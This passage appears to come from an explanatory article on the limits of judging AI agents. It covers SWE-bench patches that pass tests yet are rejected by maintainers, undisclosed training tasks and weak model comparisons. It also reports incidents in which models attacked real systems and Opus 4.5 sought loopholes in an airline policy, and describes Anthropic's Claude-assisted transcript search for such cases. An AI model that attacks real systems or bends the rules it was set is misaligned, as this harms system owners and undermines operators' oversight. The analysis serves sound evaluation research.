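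An agent can also follow its instructions and pass every test, but still write code that the project's maintainers would reject. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Whitfill and colleagues, from the evaluation group METR, which found that maintainers would not accept half of the AI-written solutions that pass SWE-bench into the project's official code. They use this as an example of quality that tests for correctness do not measure, and note that benchmarks often miss whether code is readable, follows a project's style and will be easy to maintain.

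Hidden tests also reject some correct patches, so test results can be wrong in both directions. Training a model only to pass these tests does little to teach it what else a maintainer cares about. Some of the unwanted patches may reflect poor judgment, such as ignoring the conventions in the surrounding code, while others may contain mistakes that the tests missed. The overall figure does not separate these two kinds of failure, and neither necessarily means that the agent was repeating a routine.

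### Limits of observing finished models

Companies rarely disclose the tasks they train commercial models on. The Opus 4.5 system card describes the model's training data in broad terms and mentions reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, but does not list the tasks or their verifiers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many tasks accepted only one solution, or whether the model had practised anything like the airline task.

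There is also usually no comparison model that differs in only one way. Opus 4.5 might have found the loopholes because its training rewarded many kinds of solution, because it was better at reading policies than earlier models, or because it had learned to put customers first. Comparing it with Opus 4.1 doesn't do much to separate these explanations, since the two models differ in many ways. Anthropic also warns that its mix of training environments changed between models, which makes their rates of biased reasoning hard to compare directly.

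The incidents are also an unusual sample, because an agent that meets an obstacle, explains the problem and stops would not appear in an incident report. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four it already knew about. The best-known examples therefore come from a tiny fraction of what the models did. The search does not give a rate of misbehaviour, however, because most models in those transcripts probably had no chance to reach a real system.

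A model's own explanation is also weak evidence of why it acted. In July 2026, Anthropic suggested that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. After further tests, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had said. The same caution applies to the airline case, where Opus 4.5 wrote "This is heartbreaking" about a customer whose relative had died. Anthropic thought empathy appeared to drive the model's search for a loophole, but the model might have searched just as hard for a customer who wanted a better seat. Anthropic could test this by giving the model the same request with a trivial reason.
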